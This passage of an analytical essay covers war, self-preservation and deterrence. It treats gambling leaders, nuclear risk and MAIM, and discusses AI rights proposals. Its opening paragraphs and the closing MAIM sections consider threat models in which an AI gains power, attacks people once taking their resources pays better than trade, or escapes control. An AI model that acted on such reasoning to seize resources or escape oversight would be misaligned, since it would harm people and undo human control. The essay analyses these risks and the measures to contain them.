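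They admit that the delay could make things worse. If the AI used its property to become overwhelmingly strong, people would lose a war they might otherwise have won. Their claim that rights can't make war more likely depends on their assumption that war is practically certain without rights. If people could have kept the AI under control, or if both sides wanted only to be safe, rights could create a new danger.

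Trade affects both sides of Powell's condition. It gives the two parties more to lose from war, but it can also make the rising party grow faster. In the two-day example, war was worth 1.3 to B and peace at most 1.1. If trade raises today's prize to 1.25, peace is worth up to 1.35 and B no longer attacks. But if the same trade also strengthens A, so that B's chance of winning tomorrow falls from 0.2 to 0.1, B can expect to get nothing tomorrow. Peace is then worth at most 1.25, so B attacks.

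Salib and Goldstein's main answer is to combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or buying weapons, and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Fines would have to reflect how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private. These limits could slow the shift in power, but only while courts and regulators could detect violations and enforce the penalties.

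They recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. People would show they were serious about cooperating by giving up the chance to take all the value of the systems' work. They respond to the objection that rights might be hard to withdraw by saying that people would probably unite to override the rights if AI systems did something terrifying. This reassures people but weakens the proposal, because an AI that expects frightened people to cancel its rights has less reason to rely on those rights.

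### When the stronger side no longer needs a deal

The proposal also requires the AI to remain weak enough to fear a war or to benefit from trade. Salib and Goldstein think it could remain so for a long time. An AI could ignore the downsides of attacking only if it could win quickly, with few losses and almost no risk of defeat, and before people could destroy the resources it wanted. They suggest that people could preserve some of that risk with an off switch that works only some of the time, or with a system that, in an emergency, would cripple the production of advanced chips, which would matter far more to the AI than to most people.

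However, attacking can make sense for an AI before it is almost all-powerful. It makes sense once the AI expects to gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them, after allowing for the effort, losses and risk of taking them. The AI could reach that point while it still had useful work for people to do.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference with the most powerful systems: "We are dead either way." That follows if the AI doesn't care about people at all. An AI that puts its own survival first but has some concern for people might spare them once it was secure, as Christiano argued, even if it had nothing left to gain from trading with them.

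## Leaders who expect to lose power

A state that goes to war to survive bears the losses itself, but a political leader can keep a war going to stay in office while other people bear most of the losses. The war may then make sense for the leader even though the country would do much better to settle.

### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats it as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on others' behalf but has different interests and knows more than they do. A head of state usually knows more than the public about how a foreign war is going, so the public can't easily tell a sensible decision to fight on from a selfish one.

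Suppose a country is losing a war, and its leader can settle or escalate. Escalation has a 30% chance of working, in which case the leader stays in power and the country loses 20. If it fails, the leader falls from power and the country loses 100.

| | Leader's chance of staying in power | Expected cost to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | 10% | 10 |
| Escalate | 30% | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76 |

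A leader who cares only about staying in power escalates, because losing badly is no worse for this leader than losing moderately. Both end in removal. Escalating triples the leader's chance of staying in power but makes the country's expected loss more than seven times as large. Chiozza and Goemans call the leader's punishment "truncated" in *Peace through Insecurity*, since nobody can lose more time in office than they had left.

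A leader who cares somewhat about the country may still escalate. In the rule from the first section, escalating adds 0.2 to the leader's chance of staying in power and 66 to the losses of others. If staying in power is worth 100 to the leader, the leader will escalate whenever w, the weight given to others' losses, is below about 0.3.

The size of the disaster affects a leader's choice only through w. A completely indifferent leader (w = 0) would make the same choice if the harm from failure were 100,000 instead of 100. A leader with w = 0.01 would escalate unless the harm exceeded about 2,860. A leader who expects to be killed after any defeat would personally lose little more even from human extinction.

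### Which leaders fight on

The gamble is attractive only if settling is nearly as bad for the leader as a disastrous defeat. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compares what happens to leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes after a war. They can stay in power, lose it, or lose it and also suffer exile, imprisonment or death. Only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to suffer exile, imprisonment or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one.

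Suppose staying in power is worth 1 to a leader, a quiet retirement 0.6, and prison or death 0. Fighting on offers a 30% chance of staying in power and a 70% chance of prison or death, so it is worth 0.3. A dictator who could survive a moderate defeat gets 1 by settling, and an elected leader who would merely retire gets 0.6. A leader who would go to prison after any defeat gets 0 by settling, so only this leader fights on.

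In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) describes mixed regimes as those that contain several competing groups but shut much of the population out of power. The book's case studies include Germany in the First World War. In early 1917, Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning, although its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. They hoped to starve Britain into making peace first.

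In the statistical comparison, wars with a losing mixed regime lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. That fits the theory, but competing groups might also prolong a war because each can block a settlement. Evidence about individual leaders helps to separate these explanations. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok, 2016) argues that leaders who are responsible for a civil war expect more punishment for doing badly, both from their own side and from their opponents. In data on government and rebel leaders from 1980 to 2011, civil wars were less likely to end while a responsible leader was in charge, which supports this argument.

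### Does insecurity start wars?

One might also expect leaders in trouble to start conflicts, to win glory or to distract the public. Chiozza and Goemans tested this with data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. For each year, they recorded whether each leader lost office and whether each started an international crisis. Because they tracked leaders instead of countries, they could attribute a crisis to the right leader when power changed hands. For example, they attributed a 1953 US crisis with Guatemala to President Eisenhower and not to Truman, who left office that January.

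A leader may start a crisis out of insecurity or become insecure because of the crisis. To separate these effects, Chiozza and Goemans used a two-stage method, which estimates the risk of losing office and the risk of a crisis from other factors, then uses the estimates to measure how each risk affects the other. They found the opposite of what the theory of distraction predicts. Leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, and a higher risk of a crisis made leaders more likely to lose office.

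One explanation is that secure leaders can fail without losing power. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) argues that autocrats gradually replace supporters they dislike, and that those who remain become loyal because they expect the rewards to continue. In data on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014, new autocrats and new democratic leaders were about equally unlikely to become involved in disputes. The longer they stayed in office, the more likely autocrats became to be involved in one, while the likelihood fell slightly for democratic leaders. Saddam Hussein had been in power for more than a decade when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. He lost the war, but loyal supporters crushed the uprisings that followed and he stayed in power.

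These findings count against the idea that any threat to a leader's job is dangerous. They are weaker evidence against the idea that leaders gamble when a war is already going badly, since most of the leaders in the data were not fighting such a war. The method also leaves out some important causes of conflict, such as the military balance between two particular countries.

How a leader expects to lose power may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8% of leaders who lost office in a regular way, such as through an election, then suffered exile, prison or death, compared with about 80% of those who lost it irregularly, such as in a coup. In their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans concluded that leaders who expect a regular departure have much to lose by fighting, while those who fear a violent one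 have little to lose and may gain. Alexandre Debs and Goemans reached a related conclusion in 2010 from a formal model, which they tested on wars involving non-democratic governments. In their model, leaders will concede more to avoid war when its outcome has less effect on whether they stay in office and when losing office is less dangerous.

A separate study by Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström found that limited democracies were more aggressive than either dictatorships or full democracies between 1816 and 2000. In their model, leaders of both kinds of democracy may lose power if they fail to stand up to a foreign threat, but only a full democracy's voters also punish a leader who attacks a country that isn't hostile. Because this explanation doesn't involve gambling, comparisons between types of government can't show by themselves that leaders' fear of prison or death causes the fighting.

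### Hitler's last orders

By late 1944, Hitler had almost no prospect of surviving defeat. The Allies were demanding unconditional surrender. In December, he used Germany's last large reserves to attack through the Ardennes in Belgium, hoping to split the American and British armies and force a settlement in the west. The attack failed, but he kept fighting, and more than a million German soldiers died in the last months of the war.

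On 19 March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply facilities in Germany that the enemy might use. Historians often call this order the Nero Decree. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had argued that the German people would need them after the war. According to Speer, Hitler replied that if the war was lost, the people were lost too, and that there was no need to preserve even what they would need for a basic existence.

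The Ardennes attack was a gamble for resurrection, but the decree could hardly have saved Hitler. If Speer reported him accurately, by then he was indifferent to the survival of his own people or wanted to punish them. The decree shows how little a leader in that position may care about the consequences for others, but it is not good evidence of what leaders do to survive.

His subordinates carried out only part of the order. The army blew up many bridges, often for ordinary military reasons, but most of western Germany's industrial plant survived the war. Speer urged generals, regional party leaders and factory managers not to comply. On 30 March, he persuaded Hitler to put his ministry in charge of the demolitions and to let it disable factories temporarily instead of wrecking them. Speer later exaggerated his role. Many managers and local officials had already decided to save their factories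 and towns, and the Allied advance left little time to destroy them.

These people expected to live in Germany after Hitler was gone, so they would have borne the losses he was ignoring. They were not necessarily more humane, and subordinates who protect their own communities may still help to destroy others. During the same months, guards forced huge numbers of concentration camp prisoners to march away from the advancing armies and shot many who couldn't keep up.

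### How many people have to obey?

A leader who wants to destroy a country's industry needs thousands of people to set the explosives. If ten people must each cooperate, and each is 80% likely to obey, there is only about an 11% chance that the order is carried out. With three people, the chance is 51%. A weapon that a few people can use is therefore more dangerous in a desperate leader's hands than an equally destructive campaign that needs an army. This is one reason control over nuclear weapons matters so much. Machines that carried out orders without question would also remove the chance that people refuse.

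The calculation assumes that people decide independently and that the leader can't replace those who refuse. If the leader can try one replacement for each of the ten, the chance that the order is carried out rises from 11% to about 66%. The chance may be higher still for long-serving autocrats, because they have had years to remove the people they distrust.

Shared command helps most when the people who must agree have a future without the leader and don't all owe their positions to the leader. A general who would be executed alongside the president has the same reason to gamble. Offering subordinates safety if they refuse a criminal order could therefore prevent a disaster even when nobody can reach a deal with the leader. In October 1918, German sailors refused to sail when their admirals planned a final battle against the British navy, even though Germany was already seeking an armistice.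 Their mutiny grew into a revolution that ended the monarchy.

Sharing responsibility can also make it easier for a leader to stop fighting. When a state was losing a war against another state, the war tended to end sooner after the leader replaced the foreign minister. One possible reason is that a new minister can make concessions while the old one takes the blame.

### A safe way out

A leader who could leave office without being killed or imprisoned would have less reason to gamble. Opponents can promise this, but they can break the promise once they have power, which is the commitment problem from the previous section. Exile puts the leader out of their reach. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) contrasts Idi Amin, who fled Uganda in 1979 as his enemies closed in on the capital and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought to the death in Libya in 2011 although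 several states had offered him refuge.

Goemans counts exile as a punishment, but for a leader to accept it, it only has to be better than the gamble. In the example at the start of this section, suppose staying in power is worth 1 to the leader, prison or death is worth 0, and exile is worth e, which is between 0 and 1.

| Offer of exile | Value of settling | Value of escalating | Leader settles if |
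|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | Never |
| Only if the leader settles now | 0.1 + 0.9e | 0.3 | e is above 0.22 |
| Even after a failed escalation | 0.1 + 0.9e | 0.3 + 0.7e | Never |

An offer of exile can persuade the leader to settle even if exile is far worse than staying in power. But the offer has to expire. If exile will still be available after a disaster, the leader may as well gamble and flee only if the gamble fails.

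Krcmaric studied how the prospect of prosecution affects this choice. In 1998, British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, the first time a former leader had been arrested in a foreign country for international crimes. Before then, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as other leaders to go into exile. Afterwards, they were about seven times less likely, and civil wars lasted longer when such leaders were in power. The sharp change supports the argument that they had become afraid to leave. But many other things changed in the late 1990s, including the creation of international courts, so the arrest may not have caused it.

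One objection to safe exit is that it rewards people for terrible crimes and leads future rulers to expect that they can escape punishment. Some researchers have found that prosecutions deter abuses, while others doubt this because international courts have no police of their own. The political scientist Michael Gilligan argues that the International Criminal Court can deter some atrocities without prolonging any dictator's rule. Krcmaric replies that Gilligan's model assumes a country loses nothing by sheltering a wanted leader, although powerful governments can put pressure on the host.

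Both effects may be real, so whether safe exit reduces total harm depends on how large each one is. Suppose that without safe exit, 10 rulers out of 100 commit mass atrocities and 6 of those 10 later make a desperate last gamble. With safe exit, 15 commit atrocities but only 3 of them gamble. Five more rulers commit atrocities and three fewer gamble, so safe exit reduces total harm if a gamble does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as one ruler's atrocities. That would easily be true if the gamble could endanger humanity. But if safe exit tripled the number of rulers who commit atrocities to 30, and a fifth of them still gambled, there would be 6 gambles, as before, and many more victims.

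The case for safe exit is therefore strongest when a leader could do far more harm than they have already done, and weakest when the offer is a general promise to all rulers. Offering it only in an emergency would limit how much it encourages future crimes, though rulers might come to expect it. Safe exit would also deny justice to the victims, which this calculation does not include.

Leaders also have to believe that the offer will last. Charles Taylor gave up power in Liberia in 2003 and went into exile in Nigeria. Three years later, under international pressure, Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and he was eventually sentenced to 50 years in prison for war crimes in Sierra Leone. His punishment brought justice for his victims, but it also gave other leaders who expect to lose power a reason to distrust offers of exile.

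## Deterrence: survival secured by threatening everyone

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would leave the attacker worse off than if it had not attacked. States that distrust each other's promises can avoid war this way, without goodwill or a court to enforce those promises, if each knows that attacking would lead to its own destruction. But nuclear deterrence requires states to keep weapons ready that could kill a large share of humanity, including people in countries outside the conflict.

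### A threat that survives an attack

Suppose state A is considering a surprise attack on state B's nuclear forces. The attack destroys all of them with probability s. If it fails, B retaliates with whatever is left and does A harm worth H. The attack also costs A an amount c either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make the attack worthwhile:

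(c + (1 − s)H) / s.

The table below shows the results for c = 10 and H = 1,000. The last column multiplies H by 5%, for a case in which B probably wouldn't retaliate.

| Chance that the attack destroys all B's weapons | Gain A needs if B is sure to retaliate | Gain A needs if B is 5% likely to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 122 | 17 |
| 50% | 1,020 | 70 |
| 10% | 9,100 | 550 |

B therefore wants weapons that A can't find or destroy, such as missiles on submarines. These weapons give B a second-strike capability, which also makes it safer for a frightened state to wait.

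The last column reflects the problem of credibility. Once A has destroyed B's cities, retaliation won't bring anyone back. A state that wanted only to survive would gain little by retaliating, and one with some concern for A's population would have a reason not to. So deterrence depends on a threat that B might have no reason to carry out. It can still work, as the table also shows, because even a 5% chance of retaliation can outweigh anything A could hope to win if the retaliation would be terrible enough.

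Schelling writes that a state can make such threats more believable by staking its honour on them, giving the weapons to whoever is most determined to use them, or stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet army, but its destruction would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war.

A threat also needs a credible promise that the enemy will be spared if it behaves. Otherwise, the enemy has no reason to behave. Schelling warned that threatening all-out retaliation for any offence can also backfire, because an enemy that decides to commit even a small offence then has a strong reason to begin with an all-out attack.

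### The threat that leaves something to chance

No sane government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, so threatening to do so isn't believable. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes a step that might lead to war through accident, panic or misunderstanding, without having to decide to start one.

Suppose a dispute is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. To win, A will accept up to about a 1% risk of war, while B will accept only about 0.6%. If A does something that creates a 0.8% risk, B should give in. A's threat is credible because A is willing to run that risk.

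Neither side knows the other's limit. If both hold out, they run a real risk of war. Over ten crises that each carry a 0.8% risk, the chance of war is about 8%.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how deterrence can depend on chance. American ships dropped small practice charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Kennedy and Khrushchev had no part in this. Accounts of the argument differ, so it's hard to say how close the crew came to firing the torpedo.

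### Why a state that wants to be safe endangers bystanders

The number of weapons a state wants depends on what share would survive an attack. If B thinks it must be able to hit A with 200 warheads, and one in ten would survive, it needs 2,000. If half would survive, it needs 400. So vulnerable arsenals tend to be large, and if B fires before the attack arrives, it fires all 2,000. Smoke and fallout from the explosions would affect people far from either country.

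Using the decision rule from the first section, suppose an arsenal reduces B's chance of destruction by four percentage points. If B values its survival at 100, this reduction is worth 4 to B. The arsenal also creates a 1% chance of a war that would do 10,000 of harm to other countries, an expected loss of 100. If B gives harm to others a weight of 0.01, it counts that loss as 1. If the arsenal also costs B 1, the total of 2 is less than the benefit of 4, so B builds the arsenal.

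If the harm to others were certain, the total would be 101 and B would refuse. So a state that would never slaughter foreigners to make itself slightly safer may still accept a small chance of doing so. It expects never to use the weapons, and most of the people who bear the risk have no vote on the decision.

### Launch on warning and the Dead Hand

Some ways of making retaliation more certain also make an accidental war more likely. One is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. After officers check the warning, a president might have only a few minutes to decide.

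The rarer real attacks are, the more likely it is that any given warning is false. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a real attack in a given year and a 1% chance of a convincing false alarm. Even if the sensors never miss an attack, about ten out of eleven convincing alarms will be false. Leaders who launched whenever their sensors reported an attack would be much more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake than to respond to a real attack.

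Delegation addresses a different weakness, that an attack might kill the leader first. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has wiped out the government.

The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, which it brought into service in 1985. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. In his 2009 book of that name, David Hoffman describes a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles still in their silos if the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, contact with the leadership had been lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully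 automatic version.

Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to fire on a false alarm. If they were unsure about a warning, they could activate the system and wait, knowing that their country could still retaliate if they were killed. But this advantage depended on the crew and the sensors making no mistakes. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter an enemy. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the system still existed.

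### When a state may use nuclear weapons

Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The version President Putin approved in November 2024 changed the condition to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. This is broader, because a state can lose territory without ceasing to exist.

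Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, drones or missiles that are crossing its border. If a country without nuclear weapons attacks with a nuclear power's support, Russia treats this as a joint attack by both.

The text doesn't reliably predict what Russia will do. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region for months after the text took effect, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The vagueness is probably deliberate, since an enemy that doesn't know where the limit lies may stay further from it. But the enemy may also cross the limit without realising it. Other countries are vague too. The 2022 American nuclear policy review reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" that involve the vital interests of the United States or its allies and partners.

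### Arsenals after the last treaty

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine countries had about 12,240 nuclear warheads in January 2025, of which about 9,600 were in military stockpiles. Roughly 2,100 were on missiles kept on high alert. Russia and the United States held nearly 90% of the total. China had at least 600 warheads and was adding them faster than any other country.

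The New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August, when the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, Moscow was still complaining about the lack of negotiations, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

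The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

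The missing treaty removes a limit that both sides could plan around, though it doesn't by itself make an attack more attractive. A side that knows how many warheads the other may deploy can work out how many of its own would survive an attack. Without that knowledge, it may build extra weapons to be safe, which gives the other side a reason to do the same.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. The military alerted its missile crews and launched fighter planes, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system.

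On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

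No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have shared his doubts. But he had to judge the warning in minutes, at a time of great tension, and another officer might have passed it on as genuine.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a more recent mistake. An analyst used a large language model to produce an intelligence report, which circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) adds that US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

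Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is possible, but many things would have had to go wrong between boarding a ship and a nuclear war. The incident is better evidence that AI can introduce false information before missile warning, at a stage where officers may have no second set of sensors to check. A confrontation at sea could also make both sides more likely to believe the next false alarm.

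### How small risks accumulate

If the chance of nuclear war is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Annual risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the annual risk of war stays constant, war is almost certain eventually, however small the risk is. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 25%. Deterrence is therefore much easier to defend as a temporary arrangement than as a permanent one.

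Nobody can measure p directly, because no war between nuclear powers has involved nuclear weapons. The long peace is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and the chance of getting through those 77 years would have been 93% if the annual risk had been 0.1% throughout, and 46% if it had been 1%. The peace was therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

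Researchers therefore break the problem into parts or ask forecasters. In 2008, the cryptographer Martin Hellman put the chance of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis at about 2% a year. He gave such a crisis a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave that use a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives an annual risk of 0.02–0.5%, or 2–39% over a century. Hellman's range covers only wars that start this way, and the last two factors are judgements based on little data.

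The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In results published in 2024, the median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. If those risks stayed constant, they would come to about 22% and 5% over a century. Superforecasters have shown skill at questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars.

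These figures are too uncertain to show whether the risk is rising from year to year, but they are all well above zero. Even Hellman's lowest figure would be intolerable for a power station that could kill billions of people.

### Would a nuclear war be existential?

Nuclear winter is a larger threat than the explosions, which would not kill everyone. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out. The soot could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

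Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops, fisheries and trade in a 2022 study in *Nature Food*. In their largest scenario, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About 360 million people die directly, and more than five billion starve by the end of the second year. In their smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 relatively small nuclear weapons leaves about 250 million people without food. Most of the victims would live in countries that took no part in the fighting.

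Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that little of the soot rose high enough to cause severe cooling. Defenders of the nuclear winter theory replied that the simulated area had too little fuel to represent a dense city. In 2025, the US National Academies reported large uncertainties at every stage, from how much would burn to how far the smoke would rise. So five billion deaths is a serious possibility, but not everyone accepts it as the central forecast.

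The famine estimate also assumes that countries stop trading food and change little about what they produce. Morgan Rivers and colleagues found in 2024 that growing hardier crops in new areas, feeding less grain to animals and producing foods such as seaweed could prevent much of the starvation if trade continued. A world that had just fought a nuclear war might not manage this. But countries such as Australia and New Zealand grow far more food than they eat, and would probably cool less than the northern continents.

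Even in the worst scenario from *Nature Food*, at least a billion people, about the world's population in 1800, survive the first two years. In a study of AI and extinction, RAND researchers also found it hard to see how a nuclear war could kill everyone. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.07% chance that they would cause extinction. The median expert gave 8% and 0.55%.

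The definition of existential risk also covers a catastrophe that humanity survives but never recovers from. Survivors of a nuclear war would still have books, metals and many people with useful skills. Farming and cities also arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could rebuild. But much of the easily reached coal and oil would be gone, and survivors might face disease, further wars or brutal governments. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century.

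Nuclear war is therefore the clearest example of how self-preservation could kill billions of people without hostility, but it is much less clearly an existential risk. That risk could become clearer if wars involved much larger arsenals, or engineered diseases as well as nuclear weapons.

### Has deterrence kept the peace?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer. Leaders can persuade themselves that they will win a conventional war quickly and lose little, as many did in 1914, but nobody can believe that about a nuclear war. To deter a rival, a state doesn't need to match its arsenal, because a few surviving warheads can do more harm than any conquest is worth. Waltz thought that even unpleasant rulers would understand this, since they want to stay alive and in power.

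No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a full-scale war, even during the Cold War. But nuclear weapons don't prevent every war. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. More than a thousand soldiers died, though both governments kept the fighting limited.

Scott Sagan accepts that rational leaders would be very cautious, but objects that military organisations control the weapons and have their own routines and interests. They may neglect to ensure that the weapons would survive an attack, which Waltz's argument requires. In the 1950s, researchers at RAND, not the air force itself, showed how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases.

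In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan also showed that safety measures can cause accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to planes armed with nuclear weapons because they thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop.

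Waltz could reply that none of these accidents led to war, and that the people involved corrected them. Sagan's evidence shows how often luck was involved, but not how often it would fail to prevent a war. But Waltz has a similar problem, since nobody can observe how many wars there would have been without nuclear weapons. Trade and the memory of two world wars might have kept the peace anyway.

Both could be right about the past, so the balance depends on the size of a nuclear war as well as its probability. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a world war that killed 60 million people, an average of 1.2 million deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent all such wars but create a chance of a war that would kill five billion. They would cause more deaths on average than they prevent if that chance exceeded about 0.024% a year, which is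 close to the bottom of Hellman's range. The case for deterrence is weaker still if recovery matters, because humanity recovered from both world wars but might not recover from a nuclear war of that size.

This doesn't mean that one state should disarm alone, because it would lose its protection while its rivals kept their weapons. Smaller arsenals that are harder to destroy, and more time to check warnings, would keep most of the benefit Waltz describes and remove some of the dangers Sagan describes.

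### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a related system for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project.

The motive is self-preservation. If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that gave it complete superiority, perhaps including a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Other states could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully. This is the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war, but the shift in power would be unusually large and rapid.

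States could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks. If the rival continued, they could openly attack its data centres or power supplies, and eventually use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen even without an agreement, but they want states to make it less dangerous, for example by communicating about which projects are threatening, building data centres away from cities and developing ways to verify what a data centre is doing.

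In discussions of MAIM, "existential threat" often means a threat to one state's power. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a country can lose its position without humanity going extinct. MAIM is relevant to existential risk in the stricter sense because attacks on AI projects could lead to nuclear war, and because a project they stop might otherwise escape human control.

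### Why sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* identifies seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and argues that most of them are absent or doubtful in MAIM.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
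| **Can the victim see it coming?** | Usually | Perhaps not, if the work is hidden or spread out |
| **Can the victim tell who did it?** | Usually | Often doubtful for AI attacks |
| **Will the response work?** | Very likely | Uncertain, since the rival can rebuild or move its computers |
| **Can the owner lose control?** | The weapons can't launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape |

Without an obvious threshold, a limit can be crossed in small steps, because each new model might look too much like the previous one to justify an attack. Training a model is also a normal activity at present, while bombing a data centre is not, so governments would have to change their idea of what counts as aggression.

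Progress is hard to observe even if governments agree on a limit. The *AI Frontiers* article says that chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials in January 2025 with a capable model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to report, or be divided among many laboratories. And the spying might look like an attempt to steal the technology.

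Suppose one large project in ten is dangerous, and intelligence services flag 90% of the dangerous projects but also 20% of the harmless ones. Of every 100 projects, they would flag 9 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones. A state that attacked every flagged project would be wrong two-thirds of the time. If it waited for better evidence, it might miss a dangerous one. Each side might also attack because it expected the other to, as in the first-strike game.

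The response to an attack is the greatest danger. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open the option of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation, in which case the United States would have little reason to take their threats seriously.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that sabotage may not punish a state enough to deter it, because a state whose project is attacked loses about as much as it would by stopping the project itself. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10 and rivals are 80% likely to destroy it. Carrying on is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 and stopping is worth 0, so the state carries on. By contrast, a state considering a nuclear attack with an 80% chance of retaliation also risks losing its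 cities.

### The September 2025 reply

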